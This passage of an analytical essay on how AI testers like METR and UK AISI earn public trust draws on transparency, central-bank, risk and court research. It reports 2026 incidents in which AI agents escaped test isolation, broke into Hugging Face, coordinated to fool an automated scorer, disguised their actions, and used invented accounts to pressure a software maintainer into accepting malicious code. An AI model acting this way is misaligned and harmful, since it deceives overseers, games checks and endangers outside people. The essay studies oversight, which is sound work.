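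A full account of the decision lowered the Korean government's competence rating by almost a point but had no clear effect in the Netherlands. No kind of disclosure significantly raised honesty ratings in either country, though one would expect openness to demonstrate honesty.

Some of the Korean groups had fewer than 20 students, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Because the control groups saw no website, the experiments also can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of what the websites revealed. For example, Korean students may have thought the decision itself was poor.

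Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest a cultural explanation, that South Koreans accept hierarchy more readily and so react more strongly to evidence that their government isn't all-knowing. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the experiments used different policies and levels of government. The researchers also suggest, more simply, that Dutch people are more used to open government and critical news coverage.

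Minutes of meetings can have a similar effect. In *Transparency of public decision-making*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2010) found that people who saw more of a local council's minutes were more negative about the council.

*Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) tested the idea that people may value the right to see government information more than the information itself. Samples of American adults read about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, or about public government data. This did not raise their trust in government agencies, and may have lowered it slightly.

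### Giving reasons

Explaining a decision has a better record. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that officials who make decisions in private can make people more willing to accept the process just by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards.

The experiment closest to AI oversight concerns Dutch regulators. For *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2021), Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 people who roughly matched the Dutch adult population. Each participant read about the real regulator of schools, health care or financial markets. The control group read only a general description. The others read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and later punished it. Some were also told the steps leading up to the punishment, some the reason for it, and some both.

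People who read about the decision trusted the regulator more than the control group did, but the version they read accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. On average, giving the reason for the decision raised trust no more than other forms of disclosure, including stating the decision alone. It raised trust more only for the schools inspectorate. For the financial regulator, no version had a significant effect.

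Even the small overall gain may not be due to openness. The participants liked punishments more than second chances, and the control group never learned that the regulator had punished anyone. Some of the extra trust may have come from learning that the regulator was tough. Three of the six researchers worked for the regulators in the study, so their employers had an interest in a positive result.

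The result for the financial regulator is discouraging for AI testers. Only 66% of participants had heard of it, compared with at least 94% for each of the other two. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that its subject may be too abstract and technical for disclosure to make the public feel closer to it. AI testing is also technical, and probably even less familiar to the public.

Giving reasons can also raise trust more than it should. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explaining a police algorithm's recommendations increased people's trust whatever form the explanation took. They think people may be responding to the effort made to explain. If so, a tester could gain trust with a weak explanation almost as easily as with a strong one.

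### Publishing the data

Bad results lowered the Korean students' rating of their government's competence by more than a point, while good results did not significantly raise it. In the Netherlands, neither good nor bad results had a clear effect compared with no information. Governments that publish their own performance data therefore seem to risk losing more trust than they can gain, at least in the short term.

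This may not apply to an AI tester, because its data mostly concern someone else's product. If a tester publishes evidence that a model is easy to misuse, the developer looks bad, but the tester may look competent and tough, like the Dutch regulators that punished offenders. *Regulators as guardians of trust*, a Dutch experiment with 5,303 people, found that regulators' disclosures about companies had a modest positive effect on trust in the regulated sector, though the effect depended on the circumstances. A tester, however, needs to know how disclosure affects trust in the tester itself.

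### Admitting doubt

Experts often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit to being unsure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) with five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, and 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the main figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some read in words that the figure was uncertain.

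People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly lowered their trust in the numbers and the source, mostly when the researchers expressed it in words. Unlike a vague warning, a range may show readers that somebody has measured the uncertainty and how large it is.

In its November letter to the prime minister, UK AISI wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about AI outpacing human control. Giving a probability instead of words might have damaged trust in it less, and journalists might have found a number harder to leave out. But a precise probability could give a false impression of rigour, because nobody has a method for the future of AI comparable to the one statisticians use to calculate the likely error in an unemployment figure from the size of the survey. For an ordinary test, the tester could instead report how much effort it made, for example that twenty people attacked the safeguards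 for two weeks and found no way through.

### Why the results differ

People's prior expectations are one reason for the mixed results. Grimmelikhuijsen's thesis, *Transparency and trust*, calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that people don't trust a government more for being open, but trust it less if its openness disappoints them. An AI tester could easily disappoint people, because many survey respondents seem to trust independent experts as an ideal, and they will learn from a careful report that the real experts had a few days, a small budget and whatever data the developer supplied.

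The effect of openness also depends on the kind of decision. In her 2011 experiment *Do We Really Want to Know?*, the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht found that openness about setting priorities in health care could make the decisions seem less legitimate. In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, the thesis that includes this experiment, she concludes that the danger is greatest in matters of life and death. She then compared policy areas in an experiment with more than 1,000 people, and argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) that openness helps less when a decision trades lives or well-being against something else. Most people know that a health budget is limited, but they may still be shocked to read officials weighing one patient's treatment against another's.

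A regulator that decides how much risk of a deadly cyberattack is acceptable might lose support by publishing its deliberations, even if the decision is sensible. A tester that only measures what a model can do avoids this problem.

Disclosure can also expose disagreement. De Fine Licht and colleagues found that showing people the whole debate worked better than explaining the decision afterwards only if the debate was respectful and rational, which real meetings often aren't. If two testers disagree about whether a model is dangerous, publishing their argument about the evidence may reassure readers that someone challenged the result. Readers will probably trust the result less if the published argument is about what the minister wants to hear.

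### O'Neill's objection

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a more basic objection in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that openness removes secrecy but not deception, and that deception is what destroys trust. People may write more evasively when they know the public will read their words. Large amounts of unsorted information can confuse readers, and disclosure helps them place their trust well only if they can assess what they read. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, count her among the "pessimists", who also argue that complex policies are hard to explain and that more openness will mostly produce more scandals.

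Her argument applies well to AI testing. A tester could publish a million lines of transcripts and help almost nobody judge whether it had tested the model properly. A dishonest tester might even prefer to publish everything, because a serious failure would be harder to find.

The usual reply is that others can do the checking for the public. Academics can repeat the analysis, journalists can ask about gaps, and rival companies have a strong motive to find mistakes in a report that favours a competitor. Knowing that somebody might find an error can also lead authors to write a better report, even if nobody finds one. Some checks require more than publication. Epoch AI's own test of o3, for example, required access to the model as well as to the problems.

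Outside checks can make an oversight body more trustworthy, but they increase public trust only if people learn that someone checked the report and trust the checker. A voter who can't assess UK AISI's methods can't assess a professor's criticism of them either, but she can notice whether critics with different interests agree. If a rival developer, a safety campaigner and a sceptical academic all examine the same data and find no serious mistake, she has good evidence that the report is sound, even if she hasn't read the transcripts.

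### What testers have to withhold

These critics can check only what AI testers disclose, and testers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Publishing a working technique for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. Developers also have trade secrets, and governments classify some evidence.

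A redaction in a test report can hide dangerous instructions or an embarrassing failure, and readers can't see which. Those who already suspect the tester of protecting the developer will tend to assume it hides a failure. One remedy is to set rules before the test about what the tester will withhold, who decides and for how long. If every tester always removes working attack code, readers have no reason to take its absence as a sign of the developer's influence.

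Delaying publication is often better than permanent secrecy. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details once the maker has had time to fix it. A tester could do the same with a jailbreak, but not with instructions for making a biological weapon, which would stay dangerous no matter how many models developers fixed.

For material that must remain secret, a second body with permission to read the full report could say publicly whether the shorter public version is fair. The tester could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text. If the full report came out later, anyone could recalculate the code to check whether the text had changed since the hash was published. Neither measure helps if the tester publishes nothing, as the White House reportedly required of CAISI for much of its work in 2026.

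### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

METR faced most of these problems in August 2026. The month before, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July. Eight days later it announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour and that their assessment would inform OpenAI's own report.

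#### What METR saw

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work in detail. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. With the help of AI, they also read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

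OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which gave it some room to choose what METR saw. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by the simpler rule that they mentioned the message board. METR then looked for the agents that had sent 100 random messages, and estimated from this that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a useful check on whether OpenAI held back transcripts, although the messages also came from OpenAI.

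The terms kept METR from examining many important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. A day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such investigations should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this included tracing the behaviour to its causes and judging the developer's remedies. METR accepted that a full investigation might take months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

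#### What METR could publish

OpenAI let METR describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used.

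On the first page, METR states that, apart from the omissions it marks, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". As usual, METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

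METR was equally open about its doubts. No human could read all the transcripts in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had deliberately disguised, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

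METR therefore disclosed a great deal about its methods, reasoning and doubts, but little of its data. On the hygiene-factor view, these admissions could reduce trust in METR among readers who expected something more thorough. But they also give a careful reader the best grounds for trusting it, because a captured investigator would have had little reason to make them.

#### Two accounts of one attack

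METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report and was not asked to confirm it. Forlini (2026) compares the two reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

METR concluded that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the message board. Many had impossible tasks, however, and thought the scorer might detect that they had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed a check for such cheating.

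OpenAI's account covers a longer period and more of the company's own conduct. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted that it had missed warning signs weeks before the breach. Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the company traced the behaviour to May and blamed a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as much as a failure of security.

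OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but its reassurances need more checking. Its report claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought some of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit. The public therefore got an independent account of the agents' actions but had to rely on OpenAI for most information about the company's own conduct.

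Both reports attribute much of the cheating to impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, since both rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on METR's work.

#### What outsiders can still check

Hugging Face is a better comparison because it has its own records. In July it published a technical account with code and evidence from its systems. According to that account, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's transcripts also show them losing access then. If OpenAI had given METR a badly altered record of the attack, inconsistencies with Hugging Face's account might have exposed it.

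Outsiders can also check whether the thirty excerpts support METR's conclusions, whether 100 messages are enough for its estimate of coverage, and which claims depend on an unreliable AI assistant. METR marked its paraphrases and listed the questions it couldn't investigate, so readers can see where the evidence is limited. Other researchers could give impossible tasks to models they have access to and see whether those models cheat in similar ways.

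But outside readers can't tell whether the thirty excerpts are typical of the hundreds of agents involved, or whether the missing passages are harmless, so they have to trust METR on both. METR's statement about redactions also covers only information that mattered to its conclusions, and it drew none about how training had produced the behaviour. The passage that OpenAI removed about the main model's training could matter a great deal to someone asking that question.

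Some readers thought the terms were unacceptable. On the forum LessWrong, where METR's report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to control what they publish and to have the same kind of access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. The Board can demand records and publish its findings without the airline's approval, while METR had to negotiate access and publication with OpenAI.

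## Track record, errors and corrections

Readers who can't inspect an investigator's evidence can still check how its earlier findings turned out. Weather forecasters earn the trust of people who know no physics this way, because anyone can compare the evening's forecast with the next day's weather. This only works if the forecasts are definite enough to be wrong and if people can find out what happened without asking the forecaster.

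### Central banks and inflation

Central banks meet both conditions unusually well. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, has a public inflation target, which was just under 2% a year in 2015. Statistical offices publish the actual rate every month, and people get a rough idea of it from buying groceries.

Christelis, Georgarakos and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in the Central Bank and Inflation Expectations*, analysed 2015 survey answers from a panel of Dutch households. People who trusted the ECB more expected lower inflation on average and were less uncertain about it. Trust also went with expectations closer to the bank's target, whether people expected inflation above or below it. This held after the researchers accounted for how much people knew about the ECB.

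Christelis and colleagues interpret this as trust shaping expectations, but expectations shaping trust could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects inflation of about 2% thinks the ECB is doing its job and so has a reason to trust it, while someone who expects 6%, or falling prices, thinks it is failing. General confidence in institutions could also make people both trust the bank and believe official targets. One survey year can't separate these explanations. Interviewing the same households before and after a large miss, such as the one in 2022, when euro-area inflation passed 10%, would help show whether trust or expectations changed first.

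Slight evidence suggests that people pay attention to the record itself. According to Bloomberg, the same research found that people trusted the ECB to bring high inflation down but were less convinced that it could push low inflation up. By 2015 inflation had been below the target for more than two years, so people doubted the bank's ability to do what it was visibly failing to do.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

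The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that a good record builds trust slowly, but a single failure can destroy it. His paper *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) blamed conflicts over risk on the way modern societies destroy trust, and rejected the idea that the public is ignorant or irrational.

His evidence came from 103 college students, who read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant. Some were good news, such as careful training of employees, and others bad, such as falsified safety records. The students rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. The bad news had much more effect. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal authority to shut the plant down. This is encouraging for anyone designing an oversight body, although the students were rating their trust in the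 plant's managers, not in the board.

The students were predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly. The good and bad items also differed in how surprising they were. Most people assume that a nuclear plant trains its staff, so reading that it does tells them little, but they would be shocked to read that it had falsified records.

Even a sensible observer would lose trust more easily than they gain it. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a badly run one has a 10% chance. An accident multiplies the odds that the plant is badly run by ten, while a year without one divides them by only 1.1, so it takes about 24 accident-free years to offset one accident. This asymmetry doesn't require bias, because a year without an accident is likely under either kind of management.

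According to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), Slovic's explanation was negative psychological tendencies, which Siegrist and Cvetkovich later named "negativity bias".

Later surveys mostly confirmed that bad news affects trust more than good news, but found that earlier attitudes matter too. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They found that negative events again affected trust more than positive ones, and examined how far people's existing beliefs about the food explained this. For example, news that a regulator missed a contaminated batch confirms what an opponent of modified crops already suspected, while a supporter may put it down to bad luck.

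*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries. People's reactions to news depended on both the kind of news and their initial trust in the industry. The results suggest that established trust can survive some bad news, which limits Slovic's claim. AI testers are all new, so they may be less able to survive a scandal than a body that people have trusted for years.

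### The climate panel and the stolen emails

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, had built up trust over two decades before its troubles in the winter of 2009–10. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* recounts how, in November 2009, someone hacked into the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and posted its scientists' emails online. Opponents of climate policy picked out passages that sounded like evidence of a conspiracy. Official inquiries later found no fraud, but one criticised the scientists for a lack of openness.

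The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly claimed, without a proper scientific source, that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. When an Indian government paper questioned the alarm about the glaciers, the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had not applied its own standards of evidence to the claim. The claim was one sentence among thousands, and the panel's main conclusions didn't depend on it, but Pachauri's scorn had made the error much more embarrassing.

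In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared nationally representative surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists all fell significantly between the two surveys. The researchers concluded that the Climategate emails had contributed, but that trust in scientists fell mainly among political conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

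Leiserowitz and colleagues considered other explanations besides the emails: the poor economy, a new president and Congress, shrinking news coverage of the climate and an abnormal winter. Hulme (2013), in *Exploring climate change through science and in society*, raised the same problem with British figures, pointing out that trust had fallen in many British institutions and professions and doubting that the emails could account for all of it. The American interviews for the second survey took place around the turn of the year, before the IPCC admitted its mistake about the glaciers, so they can't show what that admission did to trust.

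In *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, Maibach, Witte and Wilson found that even among TV weather presenters, those who had followed the Climategate story gave the IPCC an average trust score of 2.2, compared with 2.7 among those who hadn't. Presenters who already doubted global warming may simply have followed the story more closely. Political ideology predicted whether the story had a negative effect on presenters, but professional certification made no difference.

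Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes Anderegg and Goldsmith's study of internet searches. Interest jumped when the media covered the scandals and soon fell back, with no sign of a lasting rise in scepticism. Searches are a poor measure of trust because they show what people are curious about, but Anderegg said that independent polls had also found very little effect on American opinion. This needn't contradict Leiserowitz and colleagues, who measured opinion within weeks of the leak. The likeliest explanation is that the emails caused a real drop, mostly among people already inclined to doubt the scientists, and that much of it faded.

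### Admitting a mistake

The IPCC might have done better to admit its error at once. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) summarises fifty years of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, similar to themselves, and honest. In theory, admitting a mistake could therefore raise or lower trust, because it makes someone look more honest but less knowledgeable.

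Experiments on how people judge scientists suggest that honesty about errors often helps a scientist's reputation. *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults about imaginary researchers whose results others had tried to repeat. Respondents cared more about how a scientist reacted to the new evidence than about whether the original result had been true. *Disclose Your Flaws!* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2016) gave readers a science blog post about a flawed study. Readers thought the blogger more honest and better intentioned if he pointed out the flaw himself than if another scientist did.

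Recovering from a pattern of errors is harder. In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Wingen, Berkessel and Englich told people that many findings in psychology had failed when other researchers repeated the studies. This lowered trust in the field. The researchers found no evidence that explaining the failures or describing new transparency rules repaired it, though they noted that larger samples might reveal a small benefit.

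Readers can forgive one error that its author corrects, but a long list of them is evidence about how the author works. A tester that corrects itself every month may therefore lose trust even if it is more honest than its rivals. These experiments also dealt with wrong results in print, which only misinform the reader. A tester's mistake could do more serious harm by exposing other people to a cyberattack.

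### What record can an AI overseer have?

The public rarely sees an AI tester's successes. Suppose UK AISI finds a way to make a new model help with break-ins, the developer closes the gap, and no break-ins follow. The public sees a warning and then nothing, as it would if the warning had been wrong. The same thing happened with the millennium bug, a flaw in how older computers stored dates. Programmers spent years fixing it, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the experts had exaggerated.

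Testers can show readers that a flaw was real by reporting that an attack worked on the first version of a model and failed on the corrected one, although readers still can't tell whether anyone would have used the attack.

Reassuring findings are easier to disprove, but confirming them takes a very long time. If a tester had cleared 40 systems and all of them had turned out to be safe, we could say with 95% confidence only that it is wrong about no more than 7% of the systems it clears. An error rate of 7% would be alarming for a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

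Track records also go out of date. The ECB has been steering the same kind of economy towards much the same target for decades, whereas AI testers face more capable systems every few months, and a method that worked on the last set may fail on the next. METR, a non-profit, wrote in its February 2026 progress report that its main set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models had become too good for the tasks to measure them. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of an AI tester's reliability than of a central bank's, and the public has to rely more on how the tester handles its mistakes.

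### METR corrects its best-known number

METR's best-known product is a chart of "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Journalists and forecasters often use the chart to show how fast AI is improving. In January 2026, one of the chart's main creators warned in a METR note that many people overstated its precision.

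The estimate comes from about 230 tasks, most of them in software. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the part of the curve above 50%. From there, a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. Removing the penalty cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

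Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had topped the chart. METR's first estimate, in February, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from six hours to nearly 98, according to Aigazine, a small technology site. The correction reduced the estimate to just under 12 hours. In a METR post of 20 March, a staff member explained the mistake and looked for other weaknesses in the estimate. The table gives some of the results for the same model.

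| How METR calculated the figure | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | About 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

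The third row looks absurd because improving the model's results lowers its score. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% sooner. METR suspects that the score drops for private tasks because a handful of tasks have too much influence. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

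The error is mixed evidence of METR's competence. A mistake in a basic setting had affected its most quoted numbers, but the effect was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published, and the corrected figure lies well inside the original interval. The evidence of candour is much better. METR recorded the correction in the public log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart and links to METR's code and data. In May it added a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

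The correction also helps the group's credibility because it made the figure less alarming, and a sceptic might suspect a group that studies the dangers of AI of wanting alarming numbers. However, someone who saw only February's headline may still believe the old figure.

### UK AISI's agents on the open internet

UK AISI's mistake affected people outside the laboratory. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attack them. It had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents had gone beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

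In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and pressed the project's maintainer to approve it. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026), one false account claimed to have checked the code for malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

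UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. It acknowledged that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a badly written prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task was impossible by legitimate means.

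The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and stressed that its own procedures had found the problem. That is true, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring. The report also describes the agents' deception as precisely what the institute exists to uncover. This is partly fair, since the behaviour was new and important, but UK AISI discovered by accident that the agents would deceive strangers on the internet, and those strangers were put at some risk.

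UK AISI deserves more credit for its candour. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, with a longer technical report. It listed its own failings, though it could have presented the episode as a story about dangerous models. It also told the people affected, promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and began checking past tests for similar behaviour. It planned to have METR review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

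Press coverage of the report was divided. Country News, an Australian outlet, said it showed how lax the safeguards around testing were. The Decoder noted that critics had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of fearmongering over similar incidents, and that this charge is harder to make against a government institute. The disclosure can therefore make people more likely to believe UK AISI's warnings about AI but less likely to trust it to run tests safely.

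### Irregular and its customers

Irregular, an Israeli company with about 45 employees, tests AI models for developers before release. Companies like it aim to give the public confidence in the models, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* In 2026, a mistake in Irregular's test settings connected models to the internet when they should have been isolated from it.

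Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three in which a Claude model had got into the systems of real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). One of the models recognised that its target was real and carried on. OpenAI reported that a model had broken into a real website that happened to share its name with the invented target of a hacking exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta and Google later disclosed incidents involving Irregular too.

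In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said it had waited to give its account until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. It attributed the incidents to one problem in one test scenario, which it had fixed before the first disclosure, and denied that they were materially separate.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the statement contained "a lot of marketing spin" and that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He has a point, because four crashes caused by a faulty brake still have four sets of victims, although an engineer may look for one defect.

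In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the breaches on human error and time pressure, as Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports. He said the fix had been simple. By then he had published 11,000 words on the future of AI security but few technical details of what had gone wrong. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Irregular made one unlucky mistake or its checks were generally poor. UK AISI told them much more about a similar kind of failure.

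The difference may reflect their positions more than their characters. UK AISI answers to ministers and Parliament, while Irregular answers to customers, who have their own secrets and decide whether to hire it again. Irregular says that it lost no customers and that its relationships with them grew stronger, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Developers saw more of the evidence than the public did, so their loyalty gives some reason to trust Irregular. But they may also value a tester that lets them speak first.

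### Did public trust change?

The Commons committee thought the incidents of 2026 had damaged public trust in AI, which is different from trust in those who test it. The American polls that followed in September and October didn't cover METR, UK AISI or Irregular, so they can't show whether any of the three gained or lost trust over its mistake.

METR's correction was probably too technical to affect more than a small group of specialists. The other two cases made the news, but many readers probably remembered the names of OpenAI and Anthropic and forgot the tester's. If the climate emails are a guide, a loss of trust would appear soon after the news, mostly among people who were already suspicious, and might fade within a year or so. To detect it, a pollster would need to have asked about the tester before anything went wrong.

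## What research on courts shows

Pollsters had been asking about the US Supreme Court for years before its most controversial recent rulings, so researchers can compare opinion before and after them. Nobody seems to have done similar polling on an AI tester. Courts are also the best-studied case of people accepting decisions they dislike. Almost every ruling disappoints somebody, and courts have no army or tax revenue of their own to enforce their rulings, so, like most AI oversight bodies, they rely on others to act on their conclusions.

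### Approval and loyalty

In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support for an institution. Specific support is approval of what it is currently doing. Diffuse support is loyalty to the institution itself, which lasts through decisions people dislike. *Supremely Polarizing* (Davis and Hitt, 2026) compares diffuse support to a sports fan's loyalty, which survives a defeat but may not survive many losing seasons.

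Surveys measure specific support by asking about the court's performance. Gallup, for example, asks whether people approve of the way the Supreme Court is handling its job. To measure diffuse support, researchers ask whether people would accept changes that weaken the court. A common question is whether it might be better to abolish the court if it started making many decisions that most people disagree with. Another is whether the court should lose some of its right to decide controversial issues. Researchers count people who answer no as loyal. Someone who supports abortion rights might disapprove of the court's recent work and still answer no to both questions.

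Many surveys ask only about "trust" or "confidence" in a court. Researchers who compared survey questions found that answers to these are closer to specific than to diffuse support. If the same is true of AI overseers, polls on whom people trust to oversee AI mostly measure current opinion, which might change after an unwelcome finding. To measure loyalty to UK AISI, a pollster could ask whether the government should close it if most people came to disagree with its findings.

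### Old courts and new courts

*On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998), the best-known comparison of countries, analysed attitudes to the high courts of 18 countries, most of them European and many with newly formed courts. Americans were not unusual in how highly they regarded their Supreme Court. In most of the countries, people who were more aware of their high court also supported it more, which led the researchers to claim that to know courts is to love them. Specific and diffuse support were only moderately related, with an average correlation of 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

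Gibson and colleagues also found that people gave courts credit for decisions they liked but did not penalise them for decisions they disliked. Suppose, for illustration, that a welcome ruling raises a citizen's loyalty by two points and an unwelcome one lowers it by one. If a court makes ten rulings and each side wins five, everyone ends up five points more loyal. If the same side wins all ten, its supporters gain 20 points and their opponents lose ten. A court can therefore build loyalty even if it regularly disappoints everyone, as long as it doesn't always disappoint the same people.

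This takes time, which may be why older courts were generally better at turning approval into loyalty. Gibson and colleagues thought that these courts had probably satisfied one group after another over the years. But they compared old and new courts using surveys taken at roughly one point in time, rather than following any court as it aged. Countries with old courts differ from countries with new ones in many other ways, such as how long they have been democracies.

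Later research has qualified the claim that people who know more about courts view them more favorably. A study of 49 countries found that politically aware people had more confidence in the judiciary than less aware people in advanced democracies, but less confidence elsewhere, perhaps because they could see that their courts worked badly.

Surveys in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary in the summer of 2021 help explain this. The Polish and Hungarian governments had filled their constitutional courts with allies. About 67% of Poles and 71% of Hungarians thought the executive had at least a moderate influence on the court's rulings, and those who were more aware of the court were more likely to think so. In all four countries, people who saw more executive influence were more likely to say there was too much. People who distrust a captured court may therefore want it freed from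 the executive's influence rather than abolished.

### Accepting a ruling one opposes

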